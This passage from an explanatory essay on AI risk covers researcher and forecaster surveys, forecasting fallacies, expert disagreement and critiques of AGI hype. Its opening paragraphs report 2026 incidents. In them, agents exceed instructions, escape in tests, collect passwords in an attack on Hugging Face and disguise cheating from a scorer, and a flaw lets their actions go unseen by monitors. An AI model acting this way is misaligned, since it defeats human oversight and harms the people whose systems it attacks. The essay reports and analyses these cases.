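But negligence in hacking tests doesn't explain the agents that went beyond their instructions while looking up information on government websites. Newport also has to explain why something similar happened at Anthropic, and why agents could still escape in September after OpenAI had spent weeks on security. He could answer that these companies share an obsession and are careless in the same way. In that case, better habits should make such incidents rare within a year or two, even as the models improve. If careful companies keep having them, his explanation will look weak.

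One of Newport's readers questions whether companies can avoid such tests. The reader argues that other people will let agents work unsupervised for long periods, so developers have to find out what happens when they do. That is a good reason to run the tests, though it doesn't justify leaving them unmonitored.

Amodei draws a different conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he argues that the most advanced AI should not improve faster than people can make it safe. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

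One researcher who investigated the July attack is more alarmed. The researcher's post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors makes that easier to believe, since the next group of agents might be harder to catch. But the agents in July rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, although they often tried to disguise their cheating from the scorer.

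Amodei has to explain why speed is the main problem, since OpenAI could have turned on its monitors at any pace of development. His best answer is that a company in a race will keep skipping such steps, and that each mistake will do more damage as models become more capable. He must also explain how a slowdown would hold when models that anyone can download are only months behind and the US president opposes one. OpenAI's two pauses show that a company can stop for a couple of weeks without losing its place in the race, but neither tested whether it would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

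Narayanan and Kapoor would spend those months strengthening the likely targets. Hugging Face's experience gives them a good example. According to Platformer, it couldn't use the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself during the attack, and had to use Chinese ones. Nvidia has since launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools for defenders.

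## How likely each outcome is judged to be

Any probability given for one of the three storylines is a personal judgement, and people's judgements range from zero to near certainty. AGI will arrive once, if it arrives at all, and there are no earlier cases to count. Nobody can check a 10% chance that AI will end humanity the way a weather forecaster can check a 10% chance of rain, by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of such days.

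### What AI researchers expect

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the latest results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, so their answers do not reflect the events of 2026.

For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Respondents also estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. The last column of the table gives the year by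 which they thought this had a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey taken | Researchers analysed | Share of those invited who replied | Median chance of the worst outcome | High-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question. In the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers estimated how likely such machines were to have good or bad long-run effects. The median estimates were 20% for an extremely good effect, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, in which the median for an extremely bad effect was 2%.

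The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the combined median would have fallen below 10%.

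AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk that the spread of their answers is more informative than either average, 5% or 10%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) re-examined 1,321 answers from 2023 and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

In a 2023 survey, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. The answers are weak evidence of how likely the researchers think abundance for all is, because "extremely good" doesn't specify who would own the machines or receive the wealth.

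These questions also don't include departure as an answer. A researcher who expected AI to leave for space and do no harm might call that neutral, while one who expected it to leave behind cures and free energy might call it extremely good. The results therefore can't give a probability for departure.

### Forecasters, insiders and the public

AI researchers know the technology, but they have no special training in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought experts together with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting contests. The 169 participants spent months exchanging arguments. Afterward, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the median estimates were about 2% among superforecasters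 and 12% among AI experts.

The institute now also runs regular polls in which experts, forecasters and members of the public make specific predictions about AI, and it measures their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article. In late spring 2026, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people. The article says nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, but that it probably won't, though the odds are still worryingly high.

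Some people inside the companies give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the risk was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample.

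The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The survey ran from 13 to 15 September, when warnings from Anthropic employees were in the headlines. "Moderate" could mean a 1% chance to one respondent and a 30% chance to another.

### Why the numbers differ

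Hubinger's 10% was for everyone being dead within ten years, whereas the survey question behind the other 10% sets no deadline and includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely but expected the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could reasonably answer 40% to the survey question.

The threshold for a catastrophe matters just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, which surveys experts in several rounds. The 272 experts thought that if society carried on as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Their examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage, so an expert could give most of these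 estimates without thinking that humanity is in any danger.

Small changes of wording can also expose confused thinking. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 2042. When it asked when every *occupation* could be automated, the answer was 2098. A job consists of tasks, so the dates should be close together. The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with answers of 45 and 122 years. Portfolio says the survey's researchers aren't sure why the difference is so large. Answers about extinction seem less sensitive to wording. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends her method and reports that four ways of asking the question gave similar medians.

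Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the wording for a different reason, arguing that asking about extinction already promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. The question may well suggest a danger that some of the researchers surveyed had never considered, but all were free to answer 0%, and some did.

A bigger problem is that the researchers who answer may not be representative. AI Impacts found email addresses for 92% of the authors it wanted to reach in 2023, but only 15% of them replied. One reader of Grace's post about the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), pointed out that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. The effect could be large. If the tenth who replied in 2024 gave a mean of 18.3% and everyone else would have said 2%, the mean for the whole group would be less than 4%. The survey may also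 err in the other direction, because it probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

Readers can also mistake a share of people for a probability. In a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect in the long run and 9.7% an extremely negative one, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The 9.7% figure means that ten researchers thought an extremely negative effect was the most likely result, not that its probability is 9.7%. The other 93 may have given it any chance from zero to nearly a half.

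The many estimates near 10% also don't necessarily confirm one another. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' answers. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating what people had written, and people who quote them as evidence are partly counting the same surveys twice. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, which might reflect better judgement or only different training text.

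The groups making these forecasts have a poor record on easier questions, which gives less reason to trust them on this one. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was doing pupils' homework by the end of 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median expert expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence has also moved earlier in every round, whereas a forecaster who uses evidence well should move a date later about as often as earlier.

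Enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before 2000. Someone who forecasts the technology accurately also isn't necessarily a good judge of the three stories, which are mostly about its effects on people. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were much better on the technology than on those effects.

### How detail affects probability

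A detailed story is often easier to believe than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely to come true. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who was outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

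Some of the students may have assumed that the plain "bank teller" was not a feminist. A similar assumption can't explain the result of another of their experiments, in which professional forecasters saw only one version of a question. Some judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and others judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would break off. The second group gave higher probabilities. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and an event with a reason is easier to imagine. A reader of *AI 2027* can make the same mistake, because every event in it follows convincingly from the one before.

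Multiplication shows how much the details matter. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole story comes true is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11%. A reader can find every single step likely and should still bet against the story.

But several stories can have the same ending. Critch and Tsimerman, for example, tell five different ones in which nearly everyone dies. If there were five independent routes to an outcome, each with ten steps of this kind, the chance of at least one of them leading there would be

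$$1 - (1 - 0.107)^5 \approx 0.43$$

An outcome can be quite likely even if every particular account of it is improbable, so finding a weak step in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable doesn't show that the outcome it describes is unlikely.

Both calculations go wrong when the steps or routes depend on something they share. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal chances. If it is hard, each step towards disaster has a 95% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but the results change:

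| | One route of ten steps | At least one of five routes |
|---|---|---|
| Each step has an 80% chance, independently | 11% | 43% |
| All the steps depend on how hard alignment is | 31% | 53% |

The chance of a single route nearly triples, because if the first steps happen, alignment is probably hard, which makes the later steps likely too. This shared cause also means that extra routes add less to the total. The five routes mostly succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 53%, compared with 84% if they were independent and each had a 31% chance.

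In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but the method was flawed because any candidate who got through the first three stages would have shown strengths that made the next three easier. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

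Carlsmith made a similar calculation for power-seeking AI. He multiplied his probability estimates for six premises and got about a 5% chance that humanity would lose power to such systems by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Dividing the argument into premises is still useful because critics can see which estimate they would change. The product is reliable only if he estimated each premise's probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, and if the premises cover every important route to that outcome.

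Good outcomes depend on a series of steps too. For everyone to become rich, machines must learn the last few tasks, governments must share the proceeds, and no one can start a ruinous war first. Someone could split this into ten steps, give each an 80% chance, and multiply them to get an 11% chance of abundance. An outcome can look unlikely just because it is the only one broken down this way. A fair estimate has to divide 100% among all the possibilities, including less dramatic ones such as AI that stays expensive and improves slowly.

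### Where opinions part

The surveys measure how much people disagree but don't explain why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasons in the first 493 episodes (April 2018 to March 2026) of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series whose guests include many AI researchers and executives.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the reasoning down into conclusions and their premises. A third, GPT-4.1, combined their answers. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most with four to seven premises. About three-quarters of the arguments relied on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer.

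The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different guests, most of whom had never debated each other. For each pair, they used the models to look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two guests settled everything else. The table shows what kinds of premise these disagreements were about, and the small remainder were about definitions.

| Kind of premise | Example of a disagreement | Share for existential risk | Share for jobs |
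|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Could many good AI systems undo the damage from a bad one? | 40% | 38% |
| Forecast | Will AI's abilities grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up? | 26% | 48% |
| Present or past fact | Do earlier technologies show that countermeasures always appear? | 19% | 8% |
| Value | Is a change that is good on average still a serious harm? | 11% | 7% |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks the dangers are manageable, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI was capable of when they spoke. But LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with time to correct mistakes, whereas Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

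Optimists and pessimists contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, but in only 37% of those about jobs. The predictions that AI will make society richer and that it will widen inequality can both be true, for example if the economy grows tenfold while wages fall.

The most common pessimistic argument about existential risk was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Ten optimistic guests argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence any time soon. Other optimists said that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas animals evolved. All of them spoke before the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents collected passwords without any evolved drive to do so. The attack weakens the argument about drives, but it doesn't show whether such behaviour would develop into an attempt to take power.

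Podcast guests are not a random sample, and they may have reasons they don't give in an interview. Language models might also miss a conflict of values that neither guest stated. But Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project in which opposing experts discussed AI risk for months. It also traced their disagreements mainly to forecasts and ideas about cause and effect. The experts hardly moved any closer, even though evidence can settle such questions.

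Values might matter more outside this group. Someone who shares Schmidhuber's pride in machines as heirs could think it highly likely that humanity will lose its leading role and not see this as a disaster.

### Whether the stories serve those who tell them

Some critics think it matters more who benefits from talk about AGI than how likely each outcome is. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses statements and documents from people who promote AGI. Ordinary hype about a product leads to disappointment when the product does less than its makers promised. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the distant future, so disappointment can be postponed indefinitely while the promise keeps attracting investment and attention.

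A technology that might do anything can survive many failures, because its supporters can always change what they expect from it. People could soon see whether insulin worked, but AGI is vague enough for its supporters to do this. Cybernews gave its 103 researchers a definition of AGI, but Playtech reports that 22.3% of them thought it already existed, while 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it.

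Belsunces Gonçalves attributes much of this hype to venture capital, which profits by investing early in things that don't yet exist. He argues that stories of doom help investors just as stories of plenty do. If humanity's survival is at stake, a huge gamble looks like a moral duty, and the people who take it seem like the proper guardians of everyone's future, while elected governments seem too slow to be useful. The Scientific American article adds that focusing on speculative futures distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy, a complaint that Richards and colleagues share.

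The charge explains why companies warn about a technology while racing to build it. It fits some of the people telling these stories less well. Belsunces Gonçalves describes the movement behind AGI as hostile to democratic regulation, but many who fear extinction want more regulation, and Anthropic has proposed a law that it would have to follow itself. A cynic could answer that large companies gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

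The mean in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which probably underrepresents the leading companies, was 18.3%. This suggests that the fear isn't mainly a sales technique, since researchers who don't sell AI would then probably be much less worried. But the sample includes some company researchers, and academics also gain prestige and grants when their field seems important. The former employees are perhaps better witnesses. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the companies were gambling with humanity's future. Jeffrey Ladish, who also used to work there, says he left because AI development needs real government oversight.

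A story can be true even if it benefits the person telling it. A fire alarm salesman has an obvious reason to say that a building might burn down. That is grounds for suspicion, but the way to find out whether he is right is to inspect the wiring. A landlord who says the building is safe and wants to save the cost of an alarm deserves just as much suspicion. People who sell AI as a harmless tool also have a financial interest in their story.

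According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites people to be suspicious of what she says because an AI company pays her. That suspicion is sensible for her personal estimate of the risk, which listeners cannot check. It matters much less for an argument whose steps are public, since anyone can test those steps without knowing who proposed them.

Belsunces Gonçalves's political worry also holds whether or not the stories are true. If AGI is mostly hype, a few companies are gaining money and influence from a promise they can't keep. If it is real, those companies are making decisions that could kill everyone, which is an even stronger reason not to leave the decisions to them.
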